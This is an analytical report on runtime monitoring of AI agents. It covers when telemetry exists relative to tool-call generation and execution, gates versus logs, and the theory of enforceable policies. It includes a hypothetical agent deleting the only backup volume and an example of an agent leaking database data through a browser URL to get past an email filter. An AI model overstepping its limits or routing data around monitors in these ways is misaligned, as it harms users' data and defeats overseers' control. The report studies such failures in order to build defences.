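# Can runtime monitoring of AI systems intervene before an action is generated?

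## How an AI agent produces an action, and when records of it appear

Runtime monitoring means observing an AI system while it operates and judging what it does. The monitor can be a person at a dashboard, a fixed rule that looks for forbidden commands, or a second AI model that reads the output of the first. Some monitors can stop the system, while others can only report on it.

Many proposals for governing AI agents rely on monitoring. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files or send messages, so its mistakes can have effects without a person acting on its output. Critics object that logs and similar records appear only after the agent has acted, so they can help investigate an action but not prevent it. Defenders reply that some signals come earlier, and that an agent that has written down an action has not yet carried it out. Both sides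 use the phrase "before the action", which can mean before the model writes the action or before other software executes it. These two points are usually only seconds apart, but different kinds of monitoring work at each point.

### One turn of an agent

A language model produces only text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To act on the world, it needs surrounding software, which engineers often call a harness. The model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the harness has the call carried out. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in the company's coding agent. The model receives a prompt and either answers the user or requests a tool call. After a tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools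 and writes a message to the user. In this report, a turn is one pass through the cycle.

In a hypothetical example, a company's server is running out of disk space, and an engineer asks an agent to free some. The agent has listed the storage volumes attached to the server. In the next turn, it deletes the largest, `vol-7`, which is tagged "backup" and holds the only spare copy of the customer database.

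That turn begins when the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will process: standing instructions, the engineer's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier calls. All of it exists before the model computes anything, so a monitor could take as long as it needs to read it. The monitor would find a deletion tool that can reach a backup volume, but no decision to use the tool on that volume.

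The model then processes the context and computes activations, the numbers inside a neural network from which its output follows. They yield a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and has the model compute again. Activations therefore do not belong to a single moment in the turn. The model computes new ones for each token it writes, including every token of the eventual tool call, and the ones that precede the call are available to anyone who runs the model and has built the means to read them. (Researchers do this with probes, small classifiers trained on activations.)

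Many models first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language. In the example, the model might write that `vol-7` is the largest volume, that nothing has read from it for months, and that deleting it would solve the problem. At this point the model has generated text but not an action, and it could still go on to write something other than the deletion.

Next the model writes the tool call, again token by token. Partway through, the text might read `delete_volume(volume="vol-`, which specifies the kind of action but not yet which volume it will affect. A classifier that reads the output as it streams can interrupt at this point. Once the model has written the last token, the text is a candidate action that is complete and readable but has not yet had any effect.

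The harness parses the call, checking that the text is well formed, that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right type. If the call is malformed, the harness rejects it and returns an error message to the model. Parsing does not check whether the call is wise, so a well-formed request to delete the only backup will pass.

The next step is dispatch, when the harness sends the call to the software that will carry it out, here a storage service. A harness can put a gate before this step, which is a check that every candidate action must pass. Who can install a gate depends on where the tool runs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft vocabulary for recording the work of AI systems, defines a "function" as a tool for which the agent produces the parameters and the client's own application executes the logic. An "extension" runs on the agent's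 side and calls outside services directly. A company that rents a hosted agent can therefore check a function call before executing it, but may learn of an extension's call only afterwards unless the provider offers its own check.

The effect occurs when the storage service deletes the volume. This can happen milliseconds after dispatch, or much later if the service queues its work. Finally, the result, perhaps a message that 400 gigabytes are now free, goes back into the context for the next turn.

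### Two thresholds

The first threshold in this sequence is the first token of the tool call, and "before the action is generated" strictly means before that token. Until then, no part of the action exists as text. An intervention at this stage has to act on the context, the available tools, the activations or the chain of thought, and it has to rely on a prediction because there is no tool call to inspect yet.

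The second threshold is dispatch, where execution begins. Between the first threshold and dispatch, the action exists as text, at first partly and then completely, but nothing outside the system has changed. A monitor that stops the deletion during this period prevents its execution but not its generation. The difference need not matter to the engineer, who cares about the backup, but it matters a great deal to anyone claiming that monitoring can or cannot act before an action is generated.

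The designer can make the interval between the thresholds as long as they like. A harness can hold a finished call for half a second while a classifier reads it, or overnight until the engineer returns to approve it. The operator can also pause the model before the first threshold, but this yields no further evidence until the model resumes writing.

For text that goes straight to a reader, the two thresholds nearly coincide. OpenAI notes that because a model produces tokens incrementally, software can turn them back into text as the model runs, which is why many applications show an answer before it is complete. The text takes effect when it is displayed, with no separate dispatch step. If the answer contains instructions for making a poison, the reader may have the important part before the model has finished. A tool call is different because a harness ordinarily needs the whole call before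 it can run any of it. For example, `delete_volume` does nothing without the name of a volume.

The difference comes from how the software handles the output, and designers can change it. If an application holds back a chatbot's full answer until a monitor has checked it, there is a gap between generation and delivery, like the gap between generating a tool call and executing it, but the user waits longer. Holding back only the latest sentence makes the gap smaller. A harness that dispatches each tool call as soon as it is parsed leaves almost no time between the last token and the execution, though they are still separate events.

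### When telemetry comes into being

The critics' complaint is about telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes widely used specifications and software for producing telemetry. Its documents are precise enough for readers to settle most questions about timing.

OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* distinguishes between logs, metrics, spans and traces. A log is a timestamped message. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A span is the record of one operation, with a name, timing data and attributes that give further details. A trace records the path of one request through a system and consists of spans, which are usually nested. The root span covers the request from start to finish, and the spans beneath it cover the steps.

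Three types of span matter most for AI agents. One covers a call to the model, and another, `execute_tool`, covers running a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define the third, `invoke_agent`, which covers a whole invocation of the agent. These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still labelled "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August.

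A span opens when its operation starts and closes when the operation ends. In the disk-space example, the `invoke_agent` span opens with the engineer's request and closes when the agent gives its final answer, possibly dozens of turns later. Within it, a model-call span opens when the harness sends the context and closes when the response is complete. The tool span opens when the tool call is dispatched and closes when the storage service responds.

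A span contains little information when it opens. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that software should supply when it creates a model-call span, if it supplies them at all: the type of operation, the provider, the requested model, the server's address and the server's port. None of them indicates what the model will write. The number of output tokens, the reason the model stopped and the response's identifier are available only once there is a response. For a tool span, OpenTelemetry lists only the type of operation, though the recommended span name also includes the tool's name. The tool's result is available only after the call.

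The content of the exchange may never enter the record. OpenTelemetry recommends that software leave out instructions, user messages and model outputs unless the user opts in, because it considers them sensitive and often large. The arguments of a tool call are also optional, so by default the trace of the example would show that a tool named `delete_volume` ran for half a second without error, but not which volume it deleted. If the agent had used a general-purpose command line instead, the trace would not even show that it had deleted something.

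The model-call span closes after the model has written the candidate action and before the harness dispatches it. If content capture is on, the running program then holds a full record of the proposed deletion while the volume is still intact. Telemetry about an action therefore comes after the action is generated, but part of it comes before the action is executed, which the critics' complaint that it always comes after the action overlooks.

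However, OpenTelemetry did not design this record to stop anything. Its *Tracing SDK* specification, which governs the software that creates and exports spans, lets developers run their own code when a span starts and ends. That code runs synchronously on the application's thread, so the specification advises that it should not block or raise errors. It returns no value that the application could act on. The specification also states that applications are not meant to use the data in a span for their own logic. A developer could ignore the advice and halt the program from a tracing hook, but a check in the harness could do the same, and the harness is designed for such checks.

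The OpenTelemetry standard provides even less information about a response that is still being generated. Its attribute registry includes a flag for streamed requests and a measurement of the time to the first chunk of output. Before the conventions moved to the new repository, their section on streaming chunks contained only a placeholder.

### How long a record takes to arrive

A monitor running outside the agent's process cannot use a record held in that process until the process exports it. Programs usually export spans in batches because sending each one separately would be inefficient. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* sets default export intervals of 5 seconds for spans, 1 second for logs and 60 seconds for metrics. The software sends a batch of spans early if 512 are waiting, and it drops further spans if the queue reaches 2,048. An export can run for 30 seconds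 before the software cancels it. Operators can shorten all of these intervals, and OpenTelemetry specifies a simple processor that passes on each span as soon as the span finishes.

The table lists these defaults alongside the running example. The times for the agent's own steps are invented, but plausible for a fast model with a short chain of thought.

| Seconds | What happens | What telemetry exists |
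|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The harness sends the context to the model | The model-call span opens |
| 0.4 | The chain of thought begins | Nothing new |
| 2.6 | The first token of the tool call appears (first threshold) | Nothing new |
| 3.4 | The last token appears; the candidate action is complete | The model-call span closes |
| 3.5 | The harness dispatches the call (second threshold) | The tool span opens |
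| 4.0 | The volume is gone and the result returns | The tool span closes; the harness writes a log line |
| 4.1 | The next turn begins | A new model-call span opens |
| by 5.0 | The model is writing its next chain of thought | The log line leaves the process |
| 7.0 | The harness dispatches the next action | A new tool span opens |
| by 9.0 | The next action has finished | The span of the deletion leaves the process |

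If an agent's actions are numbered in order, the completed record of action *k* appears after action *k*, because it includes the outcome, and before the model generates action *k* + 1, because the model generates that action from a context that already contains the result of action *k*. The log of the `vol-7` deletion therefore appears too late to prevent that deletion, but if the agent would next delete an older copy of the same database on `vol-4`, the log appears in time to prevent it.

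Some models, however, request several tool calls in one response, and if the harness runs them at the same time, the log of the first appears too late for the second. Records can also be delivered late. In the table, the log line and the span are both created before the next dispatch. The log line reaches an outside monitor two seconds before that dispatch, but the span, which is sent on a slower schedule, may arrive two seconds after it. Whether the monitor receives a record in time depends on a configuration setting and on whether anything makes the agent wait.

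Operators often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage, which can remove the record altogether. Under the OpenTelemetry specification, the SDK decides whether to keep a span when it opens, based on the span's name, type and initial attributes, before the operation's outcome is known. The default setting keeps everything. If an operator lowers the rate to one trace in a hundred, there is a 99 percent chance that no trace of the deletion will be exported.

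The alternative is to decide which traces to keep after collecting them. pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) documents a component that gathers the spans of a trace outside the application, waits 30 seconds by default, and then decides whether to keep them. It can be set to keep traces that contain an error or are unusually slow. These rules are sensible for finding faults in a web service, but they miss an agent's wrong action if it runs normally. The deletion of `vol-7` succeeded quickly and without an error, so an operator who kept only failed or slow traces would discard its record.

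### Monitors that wait and monitors that do not

In synchronous monitoring, the system waits for the monitor's result before continuing, while in asynchronous monitoring it continues and the monitor runs alongside it or later. The same classifier checking the same proposed deletion can prevent it if the harness waits for the result, but can only report it otherwise.

Both arrangements can occur in one product. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry and illustrates it with an assistant for loan approvals. One check looks for attempts to manipulate the model through its input and stops any request it flags from reaching the model. A second check replaces personal data, such as email addresses, before the model call. The application waits while both checks run. A separate component reads completed spans for signs of trouble and marks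 each one as log, warn or block. Marking a span "block" cannot undo a tool run that has already happened. The platform also raises an alert when incoming telemetry crosses a limit on spending, duration or error rate. Because the loan assistant is only an illustration, it shows where such checks can sit but not how often they are right. Naik and colleagues distinguish observability, which describes what a system does, from governance, which prescribes what it may do, and they point out that logging alone does not enforce anything.

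Synchronous monitoring slows an agent down because the agent must wait for each check. If a check takes half a second and the agent makes 200 tool calls during a task, the checks add 100 seconds. That delay may be trivial for an overnight job but intolerable in a live conversation. A designer can also combine synchronous and asynchronous monitoring, for instance by making the agent wait only before deletions and payments.

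A monitor that makes the system wait must also be accurate enough to justify the delay. Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator picks a cut-off above which the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor scores seven tool calls. The two harmful calls score 0.9 and 0.6, and the five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The usual summary of such a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random good one. Here there are ten ways to pair a harmful call with a harmless one, and the harmful call scores higher in nine of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that the detector flags, and it depends on the cut-off. At 0.5 the monitor catches both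 harmful calls and flags one of the five harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. At 0.8 it flags no harmless calls but misses one of the two harmful ones. The AUROC is the same at both settings because it covers all possible cut-offs. It also doesn't depend on when the score arrives, so a detector that reads finished traces can reach 0.99 and still be too late to stop any action it scores.

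When harmful actions are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless actions than harmful ones. Suppose an agent service makes 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of harmful calls and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent will flag 9 harmful calls and about 100 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is genuine. If the monitor is synchronous, it stops the 9 harmful calls before they run but also holds up the 100 harmless ones. If it is asynchronous, it holds up none, but the harmful calls may already have run when reviewers receive the alarms.

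## The argument that monitoring comes too late, and the first replies

The critics' objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A runtime monitor judges an agent by the records its software emits, such as logs, metrics and traces.
2. A record of an action comes into being only after the action.
3. Nothing that comes into being after an action can prevent that action.
4. To govern an action, one must be able to prevent it.
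5. Therefore, runtime monitoring cannot govern an agent's actions.

At least one recent incident fits this pattern. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

Nobody disputes the third premise, but the argument works only if "action" keeps the same meaning throughout. If "action" means the text of a tool call, the conclusion is true but limited. Telemetry cannot stop a model from writing the call, but an engineer who wants to keep a backup can tolerate text that proposes deleting it. If "action" means the execution of the call, the second premise is false, because a record of the model's output can be complete before the call is dispatched. The published versions of the argument are more careful than this outline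 and give further reasons.

### Faramesh and its authorization boundary

Fatmi (2026) makes the argument most directly in *Faramesh*, which describes a system of the same name for controlling agents. Fatmi models observability as a function that takes effects that have already happened and returns a log, so observability operates strictly after execution. It therefore cannot refuse an action. It also cannot fail closed, which means blocking an action whenever the check cannot finish. If the logging service goes down, the agent carries on without a log.

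Fatmi adds that observability cannot replay a decision. For example, an auditor may want to know whether this week's stricter policy would have allowed last week's refund. An ordinary log records the refund, but not the exact request, the policy in force or the state of the system at the time. Fatmi does not think richer logs would help, because a refused action leaves no effect to record, and different decisions can lead to the same effect.

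The points about refusing and failing closed follow if observability only records effects. The point about replay is weaker, because it depends on what the log contains, not on when the log is written. If the log captures the full request and the relevant state, an auditor can run a new policy on them. The auditor still cannot recover the original decision, but in a system that only logs, there was no such decision to recover.

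Fatmi's alternative is an "Action Authorization Boundary" between the agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, and software rewrites it in a standard form, so that three differently worded requests to deploy the payments service to production become the same request. A fixed procedure then compares the action with the policy and the current state of the system, and returns permit, defer or deny. "Defer" usually means waiting for a person to approve. The tool runs only if it receives a signed token for that action. A timeout or missing policy leads to denial or deferral. In tests on one workstation, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 percent took less than 9.61 milliseconds. The boundary denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials of a timeout or an emergency stop.

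This boundary also acts after the model has generated the whole candidate action, because Fatmi places it after the last point at which the agent's reasoning can influence the proposal. It prevents execution, as does any synchronous monitor that reads finished tool calls. The case against observability therefore supports making the harness wait for the check, but it gives no reason to think that prevention has to start before the model writes anything.

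The system's "shadow mode" setting illustrates the same point. In this mode the software evaluates each action and records the verdict but does not enforce it, so the same check prevents nothing.

### McCann's definition of a monitor

In *The Two Boundaries* (April 2026), McCann distinguishes what a system can do from what its rules cover, and attributes incidents to effects that the system can produce but the rules don't cover. McCann proposes closing this gap by removing programs' ability to act. A program could only issue directives, which are structured descriptions of the effects it requests, and a single checkpoint would carry out or refuse each one.

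Both authors build such systems. Fatmi works at The Faramesh Labs, and McCann at Mashin, which has implemented a programming language based on this principle. Each therefore has an interest in distinguishing sharply between logging and their own company's product. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), from a third developer, Aurite AI, make the same distinction in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. They argue that a system has to authorise an action before the action takes effect, and they call a later decision "not a control but a report".

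McCann separates monitoring from governance partly by definition. The paper argues that a monitor can detect some violations after they occur but cannot prevent them unless it has the authority and the means to block effects, at which point it is "no longer a monitor" but a governance boundary. Under this definition, no evidence could show that a monitor prevented something. A classifier that reads proposed deletions would stop being a monitor once an engineer made the harness wait for it, even if nobody changed the classifier.

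*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses the word in the opposite way, defining a monitor as something that examines a program's actions while it runs and can stop the program. "Monitors cannot prevent actions" is therefore true under McCann's definition and false under this one, even though both sides could agree about how any actual system behaves. McCann's narrower definition is useful in practice because it makes it harder to sell a dashboard as a safeguard, but it doesn't establish whether the signals that defenders rely on arrive in time.

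### Rice's theorem and a single tool call

McCann makes three further arguments, and the most ambitious rests on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs in a general-purpose language have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

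The disk-space example shows why. For any program P, we can build a second program that simulates P without carrying out its actions and then deletes `vol-7`. The second program deletes the volume if and only if P finishes. An algorithm that could always determine whether a program will delete `vol-7` could therefore determine whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

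McCann concludes that runtime monitors face the same limit and cannot always predict, for every possible program, whether the program's next action will break the rules. This is correct about prediction, but a monitor that checks finished tool calls doesn't have to predict the next action, because it waits until the agent requests one. If the request is `delete_volume` with the argument `vol-7`, the monitor only has to compare two short strings with a list.

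Amer and colleagues prove both halves of this contrast. No checker can always tell from a program's text whether the program will perform a forbidden action. A monitor that stops a program exactly when its next action is on a list of forbidden actions, however, makes no mistakes: it prevents every listed action and never stops a program that was about to do something else. This holds only if the operator can write down the list, and if every action reaches the monitor and the monitor can stop each one. (The proof builds on Fred Schneider's theory of which policies a monitor can enforce.)

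McCann relies on the same contrast to defend the checkpoint for directives. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026), a later paper, states that Rice's theorem limits decisions about what programs do, not decisions about finite pieces of data. A tool call is also a finite piece of data, whether the software that reads it is called a monitor or a gate. The later paper repeats the criticism that runtime monitors observe effects after execution, but its own check, which allows, denies or escalates a request, also begins only once the program has produced the complete request.

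The theorem is more of a problem for anyone who wants to approve programs in advance. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check. For a rule of the form "never do X", watching a program run will catch every violation, but no such gatekeeper can clear every safe program. One example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote. Such cases may be rare in practice. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones.

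Amer and colleagues point out an important exception. Suppose the agent writes a clean-up script and asks the harness to run it. The request is a single action, but it contains an arbitrary program, so deciding whether to allow it can require answering the question that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always answer. The monitor can avoid this question by checking the script's own actions as the script performs them, for instance at the storage service, where the deletion again appears as one concrete request. A gate that reads directives faces the same difficulty if it passes a script to software outside its reach.

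A check that always applies its list correctly can still fail if the list is wrong. A rule against deleting volumes tagged "backup" protects `vol-7` only because someone tagged it. Without the tag, the gate would apply the rule correctly and the data would still be deleted. McCann accepts this and says that a system of the proposed kind will faithfully carry out a bad policy.

### Gaps in coverage

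McCann next argues that a monitor is separate from the system it observes, so it receives only what that system exposes. McCann imagines an agent with tools for email, database queries and web browsing, and a filter that checks outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent queries the database, encodes the result in a web address and opens that address in the browser, so the data leaves without passing through the filter.

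This weakness is serious, but it is unrelated to timing, because the filter could check every email before it went out and still miss the browser. A gate also fails if the agent can reach a tool without going through it, and Fatmi states that the system assumes the software executing each action obeys the boundary. McCann proposes a language in which programs can act only through the gate, but concedes that most existing agent frameworks would need a new architecture to use it.

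Oswal and Cadeddu, who also favour a gate, regard its separation from the agent as a strength. They argue that checks inside the agent's process can fail when the agent fails, and that the team maintaining the agent can change them under the same deadlines. They add that a gate can check only the requests that reach it. If an employee starts an unregistered agent with borrowed credentials, its requests may never reach the gate, and finding that agent means scanning code, deployments and network traffic. Their tool for finding such agents is not yet part of their running system.

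McCann's last argument is that small gaps in coverage add up. If a monitor covers 99 percent of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of *n* independent actions falls outside its coverage is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63 percent for 100 actions and 99.996 percent for 1,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the actions are independent. Gaps in coverage tend to be concentrated in particular places, such as one unmonitored tool. If one of 100 agents uses that tool for all 100 of its actions, and the others take 100 actions each without ever using it, one percent of all actions escape the monitor, as in McCann's example. But only one agent in 100 has an unmonitored action, not 63. The assumption can also understate the risk, because an attacker who knows about the unmonitored tool will use it on the first attempt.

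An uncovered action is also not necessarily harmful. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and harm is unrelated to coverage, the chance of at least one harmful, uncovered action among 100 is about 0.1 percent. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, and for large payments or hospital equipment it may well not be.

The same calculation applies to gates. Fatmi reports that 99.93 percent of execution attempts in normal operation complied with the boundary, and attributes the rest to faults and malformed requests that the test software deliberately introduced. If an agent in real use failed at the same rate, and its failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions would be about 50 percent. McCann could reply that a language whose only route to the outside world is through the gate has no uncovered actions. But if the gate's policy gives the wrong answer in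 one percent of cases, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 100 independent cases is again 63 percent.

Repeated chances to catch a plan can also help a monitor. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps and the monitor has a 50 percent chance of flagging each one. If those chances are independent, the monitor has about a 94 percent chance of flagging at least one of the first four steps before the fifth runs. This doesn't help if the first step does the damage.

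### The defenders' replies

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) reply in *MI9* that "we cannot govern what we cannot observe". They agree with the critics that most monitoring tools only react. MI9, a framework for overseeing agents that they developed at the bank Barclays, collects different telemetry and connects it to controls. Ordinary traces cover operations such as tool calls and database requests. MI9 also collects what they call cognitive events, such as when an agent sets a goal, starts a plan or reads from its memory. These can occur well before the tool call that causes trouble.

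A monitor can respond to such events at four levels. It can watch the agent more closely and ask a person to approve risky decisions; let the current task finish but block new plans; take away certain tools; or move the agent to an isolated environment where tools return realistic but fake results. The last three restrict what the agent can do next, so MI9 does more than log events.

Whether a given rule prevents anything still depends on how the operator connects it. In one of the examples, the system reports a violation if no manager approves a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the request. The rule can stop an unapproved transfer if the bank holds the money for those 60 seconds, but if the bank sends it at once, the system reports the violation only after the money has left.

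Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and compared it with two combinations of existing software. Both combinations used Open Policy Agent, a program for evaluating rules. One paired it with OpenTelemetry and the other with LangSmith, a tool for tracing AI applications.

| System | Violations detected | Violations with an earlier warning | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
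| MI9 | 99.8% | 67% | 58% |
| OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent | 94.0% | 34% | 12% |
| LangSmith and Open Policy Agent | 68.5% | 11% | 2% |

MI9 found a warning at least one event before two thirds of the violations, which is evidence against the claim that telemetry is always too late. But every system detected far more than it blocked. The pairing with OpenTelemetry detected 94 percent of violations and blocked 12 percent of attempts, so detection rates are a poor guide to prevention. The figures need caution because the experiment did not test whether the systems could stop a real agent. Language models generated the scenarios and the governance logs, and also graded the outcomes.

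The slogan proves less than it may seem to, because critics can accept that control requires observation. Fatmi's boundary and McCann's checkpoint both read each request before allowing or blocking it. The disagreement is about whether observation is enough, and the table suggests that it is not.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is needed for failures that developers can't predict. They are answering the objection that developers should instead rely on sandboxes and limits on what agents can do. Relying on these constraints, they reply, means assuming that failures can be predicted. This reply is only partly convincing, because a gate that blocks everything not expressly permitted doesn't require anyone to foresee a failure, though it will also block useful actions that nobody thought to permit. The reply is stronger for harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as the database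 query followed by the web request. Srikumar and Nguyen also acknowledge that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents in real time at scale, and that logging every step would be impractically expensive.

Defenders can also reply that observation and authority need not be separate. Like the critics, Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, calls existing observability tools "inherently retrospective", but proposes a layer that both observes an agent and intervenes while it runs. One example is a program that continually keeps, compresses or drops parts of the agent's context. It is meant to keep long tasks on track, not to block harmful actions, but it changes the text from which the model will generate its next action, so it intervenes before that action exists. Fatmi's boundary cannot intervene this early because it needs a finished proposal.

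The remaining reply is that a log comes too late to stop the action it records, but can still help stop the next one. The critics' own designs depend on this. Fatmi's boundary checks the current state of the system, including budgets and counts of recent actions. A gate that enforces a $5,000 daily limit on refunds needs a record of the day's earlier refunds to determine whether the next one is allowed.

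Oswal and Cadeddu also use their gate to record attempts at actions that no policy covers, so an operator can decide whether to permit them in future. The gate checks an emergency stop before each action, so an operator who sees something alarming in the log can halt the agent at its next request without waiting for its credentials to expire. They report that the gate is running in private pilots but give no measurements of how often it prevents harm.

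This reply is strong when harm builds up over many actions, as with a series of wrongful refunds. But if the agent's first action is to delete the only backup, there is no earlier action to learn from.

### Signal, time, authority and a rule

A middle position holds that a monitor can prevent an action only if it has four things before the action takes effect: a usable signal, enough time to respond, authority over the step that carries out the action, and a rule for what to do. A monitor that lacks any of these may still produce a useful record.

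In the disk-space example, the complete tool call is a good signal because it names the operation and the volume. A general warning that the agent is behaving oddly would be less useful because it wouldn't identify what the harness should hold back. Sometimes the agent's context contains no signal. *The Agent Knew* (2026) proves that if two situations differ only in a fact the agent has not come across, no monitor that reads only the agent's context can tell them apart. If the list of volumes had omitted the "backup" tag, the monitor would have had to look up the tag separately.

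If the harness doesn't wait for a check, the check may finish too late. Here the harness dispatches the deletion 0.1 seconds after the model finishes writing it, so a classifier that needs half a second would be 0.4 seconds late. An operator with authority over dispatch can hold the call until the check finishes. When there is too little time to check a tool call, the reason is therefore often that whoever runs the monitor has no authority to delay the call. Waiting causes its own problems where conditions change quickly, as in financial trading.

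The rule matters most when the check goes wrong. Suppose the monitor flags the deletion at three in the morning and the engineer doesn't answer. Fatmi's system would deny or defer the action. Wang and colleagues choose differently in one part of MI9, where they would rather miss a violation than stop legitimate work if events arrive too late for the system to put them in order. They point out that stopping an agent can do damage too, for example by leaving a trading position exposed halfway through a hedge. Missing a violation may be the better choice for a trading desk, but it is a poor one when an agent is about to delete the only copy of a customer database.

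A monitor does not always have the authority to block an action. A company that rents an agent from another firm may receive its logs but have no way to intercept its actions, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats checking after execution as the fallback for this case. Even with an excellent signal and a sensible rule, the company could not stop the deletion. If it controls the agent's credentials, it can revoke them before the agent deletes anything else.

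## What a monitor can prevent in principle

Computer security researchers studied what monitors can prevent long before language models could call tools. Their theory of runtime enforcement gives exact conditions under which a monitor can make a running program follow a rule. These conditions depend on which events the monitor can stop, and none of them requires the monitor to predict what the program will do next.

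### Halting a program before it breaks a rule

The theory begins with Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which analyses a monitor that checks each step of a program just before the program takes it. The monitor halts the program if the step would break a rule and otherwise does nothing. Firewalls work roughly like this, as does a harness that checks every tool call before it is sent and shuts the agent down if a call would break a rule.

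Such a monitor has access to the steps the program has taken and the one it is about to take, but not to what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider shows that the monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions.

One condition for a monitor to enforce a rule is that each run of the program must comply or fail to comply on its own. Suppose a company wants an agent's public posts to reveal nothing about the salaries in a confidential file. A post reveals something if the agent would have written it differently had the salaries been different. A monitor watching one run can't check this, because that would require comparing the run with others. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all posting once the agent has opened the file, which also blocks harmless posts.

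The other two conditions concern timing. A violation must be permanent, meaning that nothing the program does later can repair it. Otherwise the monitor would have to halt some runs that would eventually have complied, because it can't predict whether the program will stop before repairing the violation. A violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a point at which to act.

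Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. Such a rule requires that some bad thing never happens. Let P be the set of runs that the rule permits. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that every run that begins with the first i steps of σ is also outside P. "Never delete a volume tagged 'backup'" is a safety property. "Eventually tell the engineer what you deleted" is not, because the agent could still send the message, however long it has stayed silent.

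When a program breaks a safety property, one particular step completes the violation, and that is the step the monitor has to intercept.

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata, machines that change state as the program runs and halt it if the current state doesn't allow the next step. One example enforces the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows everything. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a state that allows everything except sending. It only has to record whether a read has occurred. The same kind of automaton could stop an agent from sending emails after it queries a customer database.

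Many practical rules for agents seem to be safety properties. *Agentproof* (2026), which presents a tool for checking agent workflows, evaluated 15 rules and found that all were safety properties. However, 15 rules from one evaluation can't show how common exceptions are.

A monitor that can only halt a program cannot make it do anything. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

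### Monitors that hold back or add actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker show that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can suppress a program's actions and insert its own. They call such a monitor an edit automaton. It has to be sound, meaning everything it lets through complies with the rule, and transparent, meaning it leaves compliant runs unchanged. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocked everything would usually count as a success.

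One of their examples is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. At the program's first action, a monitor that can only halt the program must either let the action through and risk that the audit never comes, or halt the program and risk cutting off a run that would have included the audit. An edit automaton can hold the actions back while letting the program continue as if they had happened. When the program performs the audit, the automaton releases all the actions at once, much as a database commits a transaction.

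This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run complies with such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release what it has held. A rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed can fail this test. A program that always opens the next resource before closing the last one may eventually close every resource, but it always has at least one open.

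The monitor must also be able to keep up the pretence. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide not to send the email. In the disk-space example, a harness could tell the agent that `vol-7` is gone while keeping the volume until the agent confirms that another backup exists, but the pretence would fail once the agent tried to use the 400 gigabytes it had supposedly freed.

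*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to agents whose actions can't be undone. It proves that a gate that decides on each action before execution can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace one action with another. Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to decide when the agent proposes the payment. If it allows the payment, it can't take the money back, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with agents that would have confirmed it. An operator can often avoid the problem by requiring the agent to obtain confirmation before it pays, which is a safety property.

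### Events that a monitor can see but not stop

Not every safety property is enforceable, as Schneider noted, because a monitor can't prevent some events. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) formalizes this by dividing events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by halting the system, and only-observable ones, such as the tick of a clock, which it can't prevent.

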